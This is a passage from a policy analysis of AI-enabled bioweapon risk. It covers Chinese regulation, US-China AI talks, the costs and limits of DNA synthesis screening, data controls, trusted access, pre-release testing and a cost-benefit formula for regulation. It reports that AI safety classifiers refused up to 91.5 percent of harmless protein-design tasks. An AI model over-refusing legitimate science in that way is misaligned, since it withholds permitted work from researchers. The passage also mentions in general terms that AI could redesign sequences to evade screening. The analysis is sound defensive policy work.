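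Some large Chinese suppliers screen orders and customers anyway. GenScript and a subsidiary of the genomics company BGI belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members commit to doing so. Smaller suppliers may not screen, and they matter because China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers.

The table shows what the law requires, which may differ from what officials enforce. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, found that regulators still focused on information security and content rather than catastrophic misuse, and that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. Gaps in the law matter more if laboratories do only what it requires, and none of the binding measures in the table specifically requires a developer to test whether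 a model can help with biological weapons before publishing its weights.

Several people at the conference blamed American chip restrictions for leaving Chinese laboratories with too little computing power for safety tests. This may be partly true, but export controls were also among their main grievances, so they had a reason to make the argument.

China is beginning to set up institutions that could support stricter rules. In February 2025 it launched an AI safety association that it describes as its counterpart to the British and American safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that China's main AI standards body has since set up a working group on safety, and that a major state-backed testing institution has added frontier risks to its benchmark. Biology still gets little attention. A white paper described in *AI Safety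 in China #24* covers AI and dual-use chemicals but not AI-assisted biological weapons.

### Why weak safeguards in either country endanger both

A contagious pathogen can spread beyond the country where someone made it. An attacker in Europe could plan with a Chinese model, order DNA from an American company and start an outbreak that kills people in China and the United States. In *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, Goldsmith therefore argues that the danger from open biological models isn't confined to any one state, and that the United States should seek common standards even with its adversaries.

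If an American safeguard prevents a pandemic, the Chinese lives it saves are not a loss to the United States. One country's gain is the other's loss when they compete for market share or military power, but not when a pandemic is prevented.

Two countries that face the same danger may still fail to cooperate, because each pays for its own safeguards while both enjoy the protection. Suppose a safeguard costs $4 billion a year in each country that adopts it, and each adoption prevents $3 billion of expected harm a year in each country. A country that acts alone loses $1 billion a year. If both act, each gains $2 billion, because it pays $4 billion and avoids $6 billion of harm. But each would gain $3 billion if only the other paid, so neither has a reason to go first without some assurance that the other will follow.

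ChinaTalk calls this kind of arrangement *contingent cooperation*, which works only if both sides act together. Arms control is the standard case, since a country that disarms while its rival cheats ends up weaker. Under *demonstrated cooperation*, each country does something it already has reason to do and shows the other that it has. In the example, a safeguard that cost $1 billion instead of $4 billion would be worth adopting whatever the other country did.

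ChinaTalk puts DNA screening in the second group. The cost falls mainly on synthesis companies, AI developers lose almost nothing, and China's leaders have their own reasons not to want another pandemic to start there. Modest testing of frontier models may also belong in this group, if the tests are as cheap as their supporters expect. A halt to training powerful biological models would not belong, because a country that stopped alone could lose years of research and get only part of the protection. A treaty with some means of verification would have to come first.

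Fear of Chinese competition is a good reason to oppose expensive rules that only work if everyone adopts them, but a poor reason to oppose cheap rules.

### What the two governments have agreed

American officials first tried to discuss AI dangers in depth with China in 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese delegation dismissed fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The two governments still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

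The talks revived in 2026 after Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments. Trump and Xi agreed in May to open a dialogue on AI, and Bessent said one purpose was "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September the two countries agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that Bessent said future talks could cover the spread of biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. On November 10 he said both sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

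The latest summit, in Shenzhen on November 19, produced less than that. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. China promised more cooperation on AI in its readout, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Trump opposed global AI rules at the same gathering while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Neither government has announced an agreement on DNA screening or biological safeguards for AI models.

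The incident channel also depends on domestic rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. California has such a requirement, but the federal government does not. Americans who oppose all AI-specific rules but want China to warn Washington about dangerous models would have to explain what Washington could offer in return.

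Bureaucracy is another obstacle. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies and offices involved in governing frontier AI, none clearly responsible for model evaluation or diplomacy with China, and describes a similar problem in China. Experts at a 2025 roundtable, summarized in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), thought that unofficial scientific exchanges could still improve safety while formal diplomacy moved slowly. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where Reuters expects tariffs to be the main unresolved issue.

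## What narrower safeguards would cost and achieve

Ball, ITIF and other critics argue that governments can deal with the danger more cheaply by controlling the physical steps, chiefly by screening DNA orders, without regulating AI models. Screening costs little for what it achieves and delays very little legitimate research. But the most detailed estimate so far suggests that most deliberate attacks would get past it, so other safeguards, including some on AI, could still be worthwhile if they are cheap enough.

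### How a supplier checks a DNA order

When a laboratory orders DNA, the supplier's software compares the sequence with a database of *sequences of concern*, such as genes that make a pathogen or toxin harmful. Most orders match nothing and go straight to production. If there is a match, a staff member examines the sequence and looks into the customer's identity, employer, facilities and reason for ordering. The supplier then ships the DNA, asks for more information or refuses.

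Screening costs more in staff than in software. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) points out that several screening tools are free, but that reviewing a flagged order generally takes highly skilled staff.

In *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union*, a study for RAND, Zakaria, Franchi and colleagues (2026) asked compliance officers at screening companies how often orders would need review if screening were legally required. They expect the software to flag 0.5 to 4 percent of orders, and staff to release 95 to 99 percent of those. Out of 1,000 orders, 5 to 40 would wait for review, and the supplier would wrongly refuse at most about one.

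AI safeguards do much worse than DNA screening. The models that Weidener and colleagues tested refused anywhere from none to 91.5 percent of harmless protein-design tasks. The comparison somewhat overstates screening's advantage, because the DNA figures are forecasts and the protein tasks were a specialized test, not a sample of everyday requests. But DNA suppliers also have more information to work with. They have an exact sequence and a named customer, while an AI company's filter often has only a few lines of text from an unknown user.

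Nobody knows how many synthesis companies screen their orders. RAND cites a map of about 1,000 companies in 81 countries, but its makers could confirm only that 69 screen and 16 do not. Coverage is better when measured by sales, because five large members of the industry's screening consortium earn almost half of the world's gene-synthesis revenue. Hovde and colleagues cite an expert estimate that 20 percent of orders go unscreened, but that figure may simply be inferred from the consortium's unverified 2009 claim to represent 80 percent of the market.

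Suppliers also have trouble reporting suspicious orders. Those RAND interviewed knew of no contact in the EU for such reports, and did not know what the authorities did after receiving one. A customer refused by one company can therefore try another.

### RAND's estimate for the European Union

RAND compared three ways to extend screening: voluntary guidance, a condition attached to EU research funding, and a legal duty on all suppliers and professional users. Its model covers ten years and has more than 200 inputs. RAND ran it 1,000 times, varying the uncertain inputs. The table gives the average results per year, compared with current practice.

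| Option | Cost | Benefit | Net benefit | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | €38 million | €180 million | €140 million | 1% |
| Condition of EU funding | €140 million | €920 million | €780 million | 6% |
| Legal duty | €660 million | €4.1 billion | €3.5 billion | 35% |

RAND's detailed results show that the legal duty has an average net benefit of €3.5 billion a year over ten years. Its summary gives the average as €4.6 billion, but that is the figure for 2036, the last year of the model. The claim that each euro spent saves about six holds with either figure.

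Governments would pay about 3 percent of the cost of the legal duty. Suppliers would bear about 41 percent, although they could pass some of it on, and laboratories would spend another 10 percent on compliance work. The rest, almost half, is the value of research that scientists would delay, change, abandon or move abroad. If suppliers passed on their full share, ordering DNA would cost about 20 percent more. Synthetic DNA usually takes up less than 1 percent of a research budget, so this would raise the total budget by at most 0.2 percent.

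Even with the legal duty, 65 percent of attacks would get through, mostly because attackers would order from foreign suppliers. Critics expect the same kind of leakage from rules on AI models, and it weakens a technology-neutral rule too. RAND estimates that benefits would be about 50 percent higher if the EU's example led suppliers to screen orders outside the EU as well.

Preventing accidents accounts for about €1.8 billion of the €4.1 billion in benefits. Screening would prevent most accidents that begin when someone outside an approved laboratory orders something dangerous, perhaps by mistake. It would not affect approved laboratories, which can obtain the same material legally. So a large part of the case for screening does not depend on AI or on anyone planning an attack.

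The American policy of November 2026 resembles the funding condition, which RAND expects to stop only 6 percent of attacks. The American figure could be higher, because certified suppliers may also screen their private customers' orders. Still, RAND's results suggest that extending the duty to everyone is worth the extra money. Moving from the funding condition to the legal duty would add about €520 million in costs and €3.2 billion in benefits, a return nearly as good as that of the funding condition.

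### The assumptions that matter most

Most of the benefit comes from preventing a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, which RAND assumes would cost the EU between €12 trillion and €28 trillion. RAND puts the chance that people cause such a pandemic, by accident or on purpose, at 1 percent in 2027, rising as the DNA market grows. It based the 1 percent estimate on a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which experts put the yearly chance at 1.5 percent.

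RAND calculates that the legal duty would fail a cost-benefit test if the chance in 2027 were below 0.06 percent. That threshold looks too favorable to screening. By the study's own figures, benefits in 2036 are five to six times costs and change almost in proportion to the probability, so the break-even point should be between 0.1 and 0.2 percent.

Both thresholds are well below the experts' forecast, but experts who predicted the results of the Cambridge laboratory trial for the same institute overestimated the success of novices with AI about fivefold. If the 1.5 percent forecast were ten times too high, the costs and benefits of compulsory screening would be roughly equal.

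Compliance matters almost as much. If the share of orders that suppliers screen fell by 10 percent, the benefits would fall by about 14 percent, and if compliance were below 20 percent, the duty's costs would exceed its benefits. The estimate of lost research matters less. RAND expects the duty to reduce European orders by 0.6 percent, and finds that costs would exceed benefits only if more than 11 percent of research stopped or moved abroad. The researchers interviewed just three suppliers and one university user, so the 0.6 percent estimate could easily be wrong, but the true figure would have to be 18 times as high to change the conclusion.

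About 7 percent of the simulations produced a net loss, mostly those in which the sampled probability of a pandemic was low.

### The British estimate

Hovde and colleagues, who want Congress to make screening compulsory, rely on a British estimate that every £1 spent on it brings £3.50 in security benefits. The estimate comes from a December 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, according to Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026), a record of a question to a British minister. Hovde and colleagues expect a broadly similar result in the United States, because few factors in the model are specific to Britain and larger American companies could spread fixed costs over more orders.

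The British and European studies should not count as separate confirmations, because RAND adapted its model from the British one and Richard Bruns is an author of both studies. An error in the shared structure would affect both results, and the probability of a pandemic is probably a decisive input in the British version too. RAND says that Sentinel Bio, which also paid for Epoch AI's database, commissioned the European study, but that donors have no influence over RAND's findings.

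The minister replied in February 2026 that the government would keep monitoring how many suppliers followed its voluntary guidance. Ministers have since considered going further. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reports that one option is to amend existing law to require suppliers to check their customers and report worrying orders to the authorities. It adds that British action will have limited effect unless other centres of gene synthesis act too, which fits RAND's finding that foreign orders are the largest gap.

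### Why some suppliers want a legal duty

Screening costs a company money, delays some orders and occasionally makes it turn a customer away. Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, argues from his experience in the DNA business that a competitor that skips the checks may win the order. Requiring every company to screen would remove that advantage. He prefers a national law to separate state laws because customers could easily avoid a rule that applied only in California.

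Hovde and colleagues found a second reason in their interviews. Nearly all the suppliers and scientists they spoke to said the biggest cost of screening comes from not knowing how much screening is enough. Suppliers can't tell whether they are spending more than they need to, and scientists can't tell which companies will flag a sequence or what paperwork those companies will accept. A clear standard could therefore make screening cheaper even for companies that already do it.

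One objection is that established companies may want a screening rule because it would burden newcomers. Hopkins lists this risk (regulatory capture) among the main challenges for screening policy. Hovde and colleagues consider it unlikely. Four companies control much of the market for bulk DNA and compete hard with one another, while dozens of smaller ones make long or difficult sequences, for which screening is a small part of the cost.

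That answer is fairly convincing for companies already in the market, but less so for a start-up that wants to sell cheap DNA, because free software does not cover the wages of the person who reviews flagged orders. RAND also expects small firms and research groups to carry a heavier relative burden unless governments design the rules carefully. Hovde and colleagues suggest lighter paperwork for start-ups that work closely with each customer, which would help if it didn't become an easy way around the rule.

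### Designs that screening does not recognise

Gammack concedes that current screening works best when a threat resembles something already in the database. AI may be able to redesign a sequence so that it looks unfamiliar but keeps its harmful function. If such designs become common, screening will protect less than it does in RAND's model, which assumes that suppliers keep their software up to date with new evasion methods.

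One remedy is to watermark the designs that AI models produce. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind prototype that puts a hidden watermark into AI-generated proteins without impairing their function. A supplier that detected the watermark would know an AI model had produced the design and could examine it more closely. But the method works only for models whose developers adopt it, and someone planning an attack would prefer a model without it. Governments that wanted every developer to add a watermark would need an AI-specific rule to make a technology-neutral rule work.

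### Controls on the most dangerous data

Restricting access to data can keep developers from training AI models on it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments restrict some newly created data about viruses and leave the vast majority of biological data alone. The paper sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what an AI model could learn from it.

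| Level | What a model could learn |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below; no restrictions |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| 2 | How viruses that might cause animal pandemics cross between species, persist or escape detection |
| 3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and medicines |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural forms |

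Some evidence suggests that withholding data works. When the developers of the protein model ESM3 left viral proteins out of its training data, the model did noticeably worse on tasks about viruses. Evo 2 showed a similar weakness.

Restrictions would become stricter with each level. For the most sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues favour secure research environments, in which a scientist sends code to the data and gets back only results that someone has checked. OpenSAFELY in England works this way with health records. Governments would have to pay for the facilities, and scientists would lose the freedom to download the data. Scientists might also have to leave the weights of any model they trained on the most hazardous material inside the facility. Nobody has yet shown that the approach can handle very large training runs.

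Biologists have good reasons to object to restrictions on data. Laboratories find it harder to check each other's results when they can't freely obtain the data, and each application for access takes time. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that open data speeds up discovery and say governments should be wary of restricting it. They would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. A vaccine researcher might reply that the data is most useful before an outbreak starts.

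The scheme is also broader than it first appears. Level 1 includes new genetic sequences from viruses that infect any animal or plant, including those that cause the common cold or tomato diseases. Unless the controls at that level are very light, they would affect many people whose work isn't dangerous. Levels 3 and 4 are much narrower.

More fundamentally, the scheme may restrict the wrong data. It is based on the assumption that a model needs laboratory measurements of what a virus does, because genetic sequences alone reveal too little. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict how well viruses will thrive from sequences alone. If larger models learn to predict more dangerous properties the same way, restricting data at the top levels will provide less protection, and governments will face pressure to restrict ordinary sequence data that thousands of scientists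 use. Either way, data that is already public would remain available.

For a university developer, controls on data may be the least burdensome kind of AI-specific rule. If users can't get the data needed to add a dangerous ability to a model, the developer has less reason to keep the model private. A doctoral student could then keep publishing weights without having to run a server and vet users.

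### Trusted access

Loosening restrictions for verified researchers replaces repeated false positives with a single delay at the start, though it does not make the safety classifier more accurate. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is aimed at researchers the Fable 5 classifier still hinders, such as virologists and protein designers.

Safeguards can restrict certain subjects or access to an entire model. Anthropic offers the model to the general public but restricts some subjects. The US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which would shut out even people with no interest in biology. A list of partners also tends to favour large customers, while any qualified scientist could in principle apply for verification.

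Deciding who qualifies is the hard part. A university address shows where someone works but not what they intend, so verification protects better against outsiders than insiders. DNA screening has the same weakness with approved laboratories. To simplify checks on DNA orders, Hovde and colleagues suggest that the government securely share its list of institutions registered to handle select agents, so that suppliers can exempt their researchers from further checks. AI companies could use the same list. It would work well for a large virology institute, but not for a start-up or a computational group that has never needed to handle a pathogen.

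Waiting time would depend mainly on how many reviewers a company employs. If 20,000 scientists applied and each application took two hours to review, about 22 full-time reviewers could finish in a year. A leading AI company could easily afford that many. With only five reviewers, the last applicant would wait more than four years. Scientists who use models from several companies would also have to apply to each company separately, unless the companies accepted one another's checks.

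Small and foreign laboratories are likely to wait longest to pass identity checks. A small laboratory may have no compliance office to vouch for its staff, and a reviewer in California may find it hard to confirm that an institute in Nairobi or Hanoi is genuine. Export law adds to the problem, because some information needs a licence before a foreign scientist can see it. But identity checks could prevent a repeat of June 2026, when Anthropic had to cut off all users to keep foreigners out.

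Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, a public body meant to help medical research as well as prevent misuse, could host sensitive models for scientists whose employers are too small to satisfy a company's checks. But it would need clear rules on who could use them. The Straits Times reports that the government is also considering whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and academic institutions that hold large genome datasets.

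Trusted access can't limit who uses an open-weight model, since anyone can download it. If open models catch up with the restricted ones, verified scientists will have gone through the checks for little benefit. The scheme makes the most sense while only a few companies have the capabilities it restricts.

### Testing models before release

Requiring evaluation before a model's release would delay access for all users, but need not restrict how they use it afterwards. The main proposals differ on who should do the testing. Anthropic wants independent experts to do it, while the 2024 proposal in *Science* assigned it to a federal agency.

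The cost depends on the kind of test. A set of virology questions is quick and cheap but reveals little about laboratory work. The Cambridge trial was far more informative, but it took over a year, cost $1.9 million, and was still too small. A trial would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in novices' success rate from 6 to 12 percent. At the Cambridge trial's cost per participant, it would cost almost $9 million.

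A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research could pay for a large trial, but it could not wait a year before each release. A university laboratory could manage neither the expense nor the delay. It would be more practical to run a large trial occasionally, use it to learn which cheaper tests predict real laboratory success, and require only those tests before each release. Governments could pay for the large trial, since every developer and regulator would benefit from the results.

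Testers would need to examine each model twice, once with its safeguards off and once with them on. The first test would show what the model can do, which matters if someone steals the weights or gets around the filter. The second would show how much of that ability an ordinary user can reach. Testing only with the safeguards on can make a capable model look harmless, a problem that affected RAND's assessment of AI agents.

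### Rules that wait for a capability

An if-then rule is a legal duty that takes effect only when a model shows a specified capability. For example, if novices with a model complete a set of harmless laboratory tasks at twice the rate of novices without it, a law might require the developer to verify users who want help with such work and to keep the model's weights private. Until then, the developer would only have to test the model.

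This design answers ITIF's warning against legislating on early fears. An if-then rule passed in 2023 would not have restricted that year's chatbots, but would still be in place for later models. It would also speed up the response to a danger, since Congress would not have to start drafting a law after tests revealed it.

When such a rule takes effect depends on its threshold. On the 2025 evidence, a rule triggered by a doubling of success at the three core tasks in the Cambridge trial would not have taken effect, because the group with AI did slightly worse. But a rule triggered when a model outscored expert virologists on troubleshooting questions would have applied at once, because a leading model had already done so.

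A threshold between those two could lead to disputes over whether it had been met. Hong and colleagues' best estimate for a typical task was a 1.42-fold gain, but their range included no gain at all. If the law set the threshold at 1.4, a regulator would cite the estimate and the developer would cite the range. The law would have to specify in advance how certain the result must be and which side gets the benefit of the doubt.

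Computation is a much easier threshold to apply because a developer can calculate it before training ends, but it is a poor guide to danger in biology. A rule could use computation and spending to decide which general-purpose developers must test their models, and the type of training data to decide which developers of biological design tools must do so. Any further duties would depend only on the test results. Most university groups would then have nothing to do, and a company with a large but harmless model would only have to pay for the test.

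The test has to come before release, at least for open-weight models, because nobody can recall published weights. An if-then rule also fails if the test misses the capability. Users sometimes find abilities that a developer's staff did not, so a sensible rule would also require a new test when good evidence of such an ability appears.

### Whether screening can replace rules on models

The June 2026 letter in favour of compulsory screening described screening as one of the most effective and least restrictive biosecurity measures, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. At least one of the AI executives who signed the letter, Amodei, also wants mandatory tests of models. These positions are consistent if screening stops some attacks and rules on models stop some of the rest.

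Suppose a rule on models would stop 10 of every 100 attacks if nobody screened DNA. If screening stops 35, and the two safeguards work independently, the rule will stop a tenth of the remaining 65, or 6.5. Screening therefore reduces the rule's value by about a third, so the most that would be worth spending on the rule also falls by about a third.

AI safeguards and DNA order screening may not work independently. An amateur who relies on a chatbot may also be careless enough to order from a company that screens. Screening would then catch him anyway, so restricting the chatbot adds less. Someone who uses a design tool to make a sequence that the screening software doesn't recognise will get past screening, so a safeguard on the design tool adds more. Broad limits on what chatbots may say about biology mostly duplicate screening and burden researchers much more. Tests of the most capable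 models and controls on the most dangerous data complement screening better.

The critics are therefore right that governments should start with DNA screening, but wrong that screening makes every AI-specific rule unnecessary. In the table, "AI-specific" refers to the legally required version of each measure.

| Measure | AI-specific? | Who pays | Who waits | Danger it addresses | What it misses |
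|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis screening | No | Suppliers and their customers | Customers with flagged orders | Dangerous DNA reaching the wrong people | Foreign suppliers, approved laboratories, unfamiliar designs |
| Data controls | Yes | Governments and data holders | Scientists who need restricted virus data | Models that learn to make viruses worse | Public data; models that need only sequences |
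| Trusted access | Yes | AI developers | Applicants, especially small and foreign laboratories | Misuse by unverified users | Insiders, open-weight models |
| Evaluation before release | Yes | Developers or governments | Everyone who wants the new model | Release of a model with unknown abilities | Exempt and foreign developers |
| If-then rule | Yes | Developers, mainly once it takes effect | Few people until it takes effect | A stated capability | Abilities that tests fail to detect |

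## Weighing the costs of rules against the risks of inaction

The simple test used earlier, r × (1 − L) > C, treated the harm that a rule could prevent as a single number. Splitting that number into its parts makes it easier to see what people disagree about. From here on, L stands for the loss from a catastrophe and a small l for leakage:

yearly net benefit = p × r × (1 − l) × L − C

- p is the probability, in any one year, of a catastrophe that AI helped to cause.
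- r is the share of that risk the rule would remove if nobody could avoid it.
- l is leakage, the share of that reduction lost when activity moves elsewhere.
- L is the loss from one catastrophe, in money or lives.
- C is the yearly cost of the rule, including compliance work, abandoned research and the harm to patients whose medicines arrive late.

### A worked example

If, for illustration, p is 0.3 percent, r is 10 percent, l is 50 percent and L is $10 trillion, the benefit is 0.003 × 0.1 × 0.5 × $10 trillion, or $1.5 billion a year. The rule is worth having only if its cost, C, is lower than that.

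The table changes one input at a time. The last column assumes that the rule costs $1 billion a year.

| Input | In the example | Pessimistic about the rule | Optimistic about the rule | The rule fails if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.3% | 0.03%: $150 million | 1.5%: $7.5 billion | p is below 0.2% |
| r | 10% | 2%: $300 million | 40%: $6 billion | r is below 6.7% |
| l | 50% | 90%: $300 million | 0%: $3 billion | l is above 67% |
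| L | $10 trillion | $1 trillion: $150 million | $30 trillion: $4.5 billion | L is below $6.7 trillion |

Halving p, r or L has the same effect on the benefit, because the formula multiplies them, but some could plausibly be further from their values in the example than others. Stopping all leakage would only double the benefit, while p could easily be ten times too high or too low. Small errors also compound, so if p, r and L are each a third lower than in the example, the benefit falls to about $440 million.

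### How likely a catastrophe is

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with a record of accurate forecasts. The institute asked for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if an AI model could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

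Most participants expected no model to do that until after 2030, but the institute then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it already could. Later in 2025, after o3's result, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 other forecasters and experts. Their median was again 0.3 percent, below the 1.5 percent that RAND used as a starting point in its study of DNA screening. Their median fell to 0.2 percent once they learned that AI had not helped novices complete the core tasks in the Cambridge laboratory trial. The second group answered a slightly different question, which also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, people seem to overestimate how much they will worry when a model passes a given test.

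The spread of estimates matters more than the median. A quarter of the second group put the chance at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

Both surveys also counted laboratory accidents and attacks that didn't involve AI, which a rule on AI models would do little to prevent. If half of a 0.2 percent risk came from accidents and AI was involved in half of the attacks, p would be 0.05 percent, and the rule in the example would be worth $250 million a year.

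*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates expected deaths per year from attacks by individuals and very small groups only. It starts with an estimate of how many people have relevant training, then multiplies by the estimated shares who could make a virus, could avoid being stopped and would try in a given year. It then multiplies the result by the chance that a release would start an epidemic and by the number of deaths the epidemic would cause.

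He estimated that about 89,000 people could do it today but almost none of them want to, so the yearly chance of such an epidemic is 0.15 percent. He then supposed that AI raised the share of science graduates who could do the laboratory work by ten percentage points and also helped them plan. The number of capable people would grow to 981,000, the yearly chance would rise to about 1 percent, with a 90 percent range from 0.15 to 13 percent, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. No trial has yet found that AI helps people that much.

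Eleven reviewers gave their own estimates, and their medians were mostly similar or somewhat lower. In the estimates of the six subject experts among them, expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000 a year. The reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning first, so their broad agreement with him isn't independent confirmation.

There is less evidence on r. The experts in the first survey put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus. They lowered that estimate to 0.4 percent if governments also required leading models to have closed weights and protection against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and required DNA suppliers to screen orders. That is a reduction of about two-thirds, but nobody can tell how much of it comes from the AI measures. A ban on open weights would also be much stricter than the rule in the example.

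### How large the loss would be

To estimate deaths per epidemic, Righetti compared three studies of past epidemics. One covered the years since 1600 and found an average of 2.2 million deaths a year while an epidemic lasted. Another adjusted the first study's method, partly by using only modern data, and got 1.5 million. A third looked at twentieth-century influenza pandemics and implied about 20 million deaths per pandemic. Righetti settled on 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million.

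He valued each life at $8.75 million, a US government figure. At that rate, 2.5 million deaths are a loss of about $22 trillion before counting any economic damage, and the $10 trillion in the worked example is equivalent to about 1.1 million deaths. An American value is high for deaths that would occur all over the world. A lower value would reduce both the benefit of a rule and the cost of deaths from delayed medicines.

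The probability p and the loss L must describe the same event, but they often don't. The surveys asked about epidemics with a threshold of 100,000 deaths, a loss of about $0.9 trillion at Righetti's rate. RAND combined the survey's probability with a loss on the scale of COVID-19, which killed perhaps 20 million people. RAND calculated that compulsory screening would fail a cost-benefit test if the events it prevented cost the EU less than €1 trillion each. If most human-caused epidemics barely passed the survey's threshold, RAND's estimate of the benefit would be far too high.

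The table applies the rule from the worked example (r of 10 percent, l of 50 percent) to the published estimates. The survey rows assume 2.5 million deaths per epidemic.

| Estimate | Expected deaths a year | Value | Benefit of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second survey, lower quartile (0.005%) | 125 | $1.1 billion | $55 million |
| Second survey, median after the trial (0.2%) | 5,000 | $44 billion | $2.2 billion |
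| Second survey, upper quartile (1%) | 25,000 | $219 billion | $11 billion |
| Righetti's six experts, deaths added by AI | 2,000 | $18 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Righetti, deaths added by AI | 12,000 | $105 billion | $5.3 billion |

The survey rows overstate the rule's benefits because they include accidents and attacks without AI. Righetti's rows assume a level of uplift that nobody has shown, but they leave out states and larger groups. A rule that cost $100 million a year would pass the cost-benefit test in every row except the first, and one that cost $10 billion would pass only in the third.

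### Lives lost to delay

Deaths from delay are easy to calculate if we know how many lives a treatment saves. If a drug would save 20,000 lives a year in full use, a six-month delay leads to 10,000 more deaths. Doctors adopt new drugs gradually, but that doesn't change the total, because the delay shifts the whole adoption period by six months.

Suppose a rule affects medicine in general, and the drugs approved in a typical year will together save 50,000 lives a year once they are in full use. That number is invented, but it is less than one in a thousand of the world's annual deaths. If the rule delayed all those drugs by one month, it would lead to about 4,200 more deaths for each year's drugs. The rule in the worked example saves 171 lives a year (its $1.5 billion benefit divided by $8.75 million per life). Delaying every drug by little more than a day would cancel that benefit.

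This is the critics' strongest argument, though they rarely quantify it. It is decisive against a rule that took AI design tools away from drug developers altogether. In the earlier example, losing the tool delayed a ten-year programme by eleven months. The same delay across all new drugs would lead to about 46,000 deaths for each year's approvals, while the rule would prevent at most the 12,000 deaths a year that AI adds in Righetti's scenario.

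The argument is much weaker against narrower rules. If the government held back each new general-purpose model for a month of tests, drug designers would keep using the previous one. Suppose a company releases one such model a year, and each one makes design work 10 percent faster than the last. A project that waits a month for the new model loses about three days. That delay would cause around 400 deaths if every drug project relied on the model, but only 40 if a tenth of them did. A rule that affected 2 percent of new drugs, roughly the share that controls on the most dangerous virus data might affect, could delay each of those drugs by two months before it caused more deaths than it prevented.

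Counting deaths also ignores how much life each person loses. Some new cancer drugs add only months to the lives of elderly people, while a pandemic can kill people who had decades left. RAND accounts for this by counting years of healthy life instead. If a death from a delayed drug took away two such years on average and a pandemic death took away ten, the rule in the worked example could delay every drug by about six days instead of one.

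Delaying research can also make pandemics worse, because vaccines and antivirals protect against natural outbreaks as well as deliberate ones. If a natural pandemic has a 2 percent chance of occurring each year and would also cost $10 trillion, a rule that slowed vaccine research enough to make it 1 percent more damaging would add $2 billion a year in expected losses. That is more than the benefit in the example. A sensible rule would therefore give vaccine developers access to restricted models and data first.

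Lu and Lewis object to treating policy as a trade-off between total risk and total benefit, because governments can also increase the benefits directly. Finding patients for a trial typically takes more than 16 months, so shortening that by even a week could outweigh the benefits lost to a narrow safeguard. A critic could reply that governments should speed up trials whether or not they regulate AI, so the time saved doesn't reduce the loss the safeguard causes. That is the right way to count the safeguard's effects, but it also suggests that people who care most about delayed medicines should put more of their effort into speeding up trials.

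### Guessed probabilities

No terrorist has yet caused an epidemic by releasing an engineered virus, but that record is weak evidence about p, the yearly chance of such an event, because it is consistent with very different values. The chance of seeing no such epidemic in the past 50 years would have been 60 percent if p had been 1 percent, and almost 100 percent if p had been 0.005 percent.

Righetti's least certain input is how many capable people would try. He estimated about one attempt per 100 million people per year from past plots involving unconventional weapons, and about ten times as many from rates of other extreme violence. Some of the people he surveyed gave answers thousands of times higher, which he thought might be a misunderstanding. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a similar formula, multiplying the number of attacks, the chance of success and the harm, but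 for biology it assigns no values to the number of attacks or the harm. Researchers can defensibly leave those values out, but a government deciding on a rule has to estimate them, at least implicitly.

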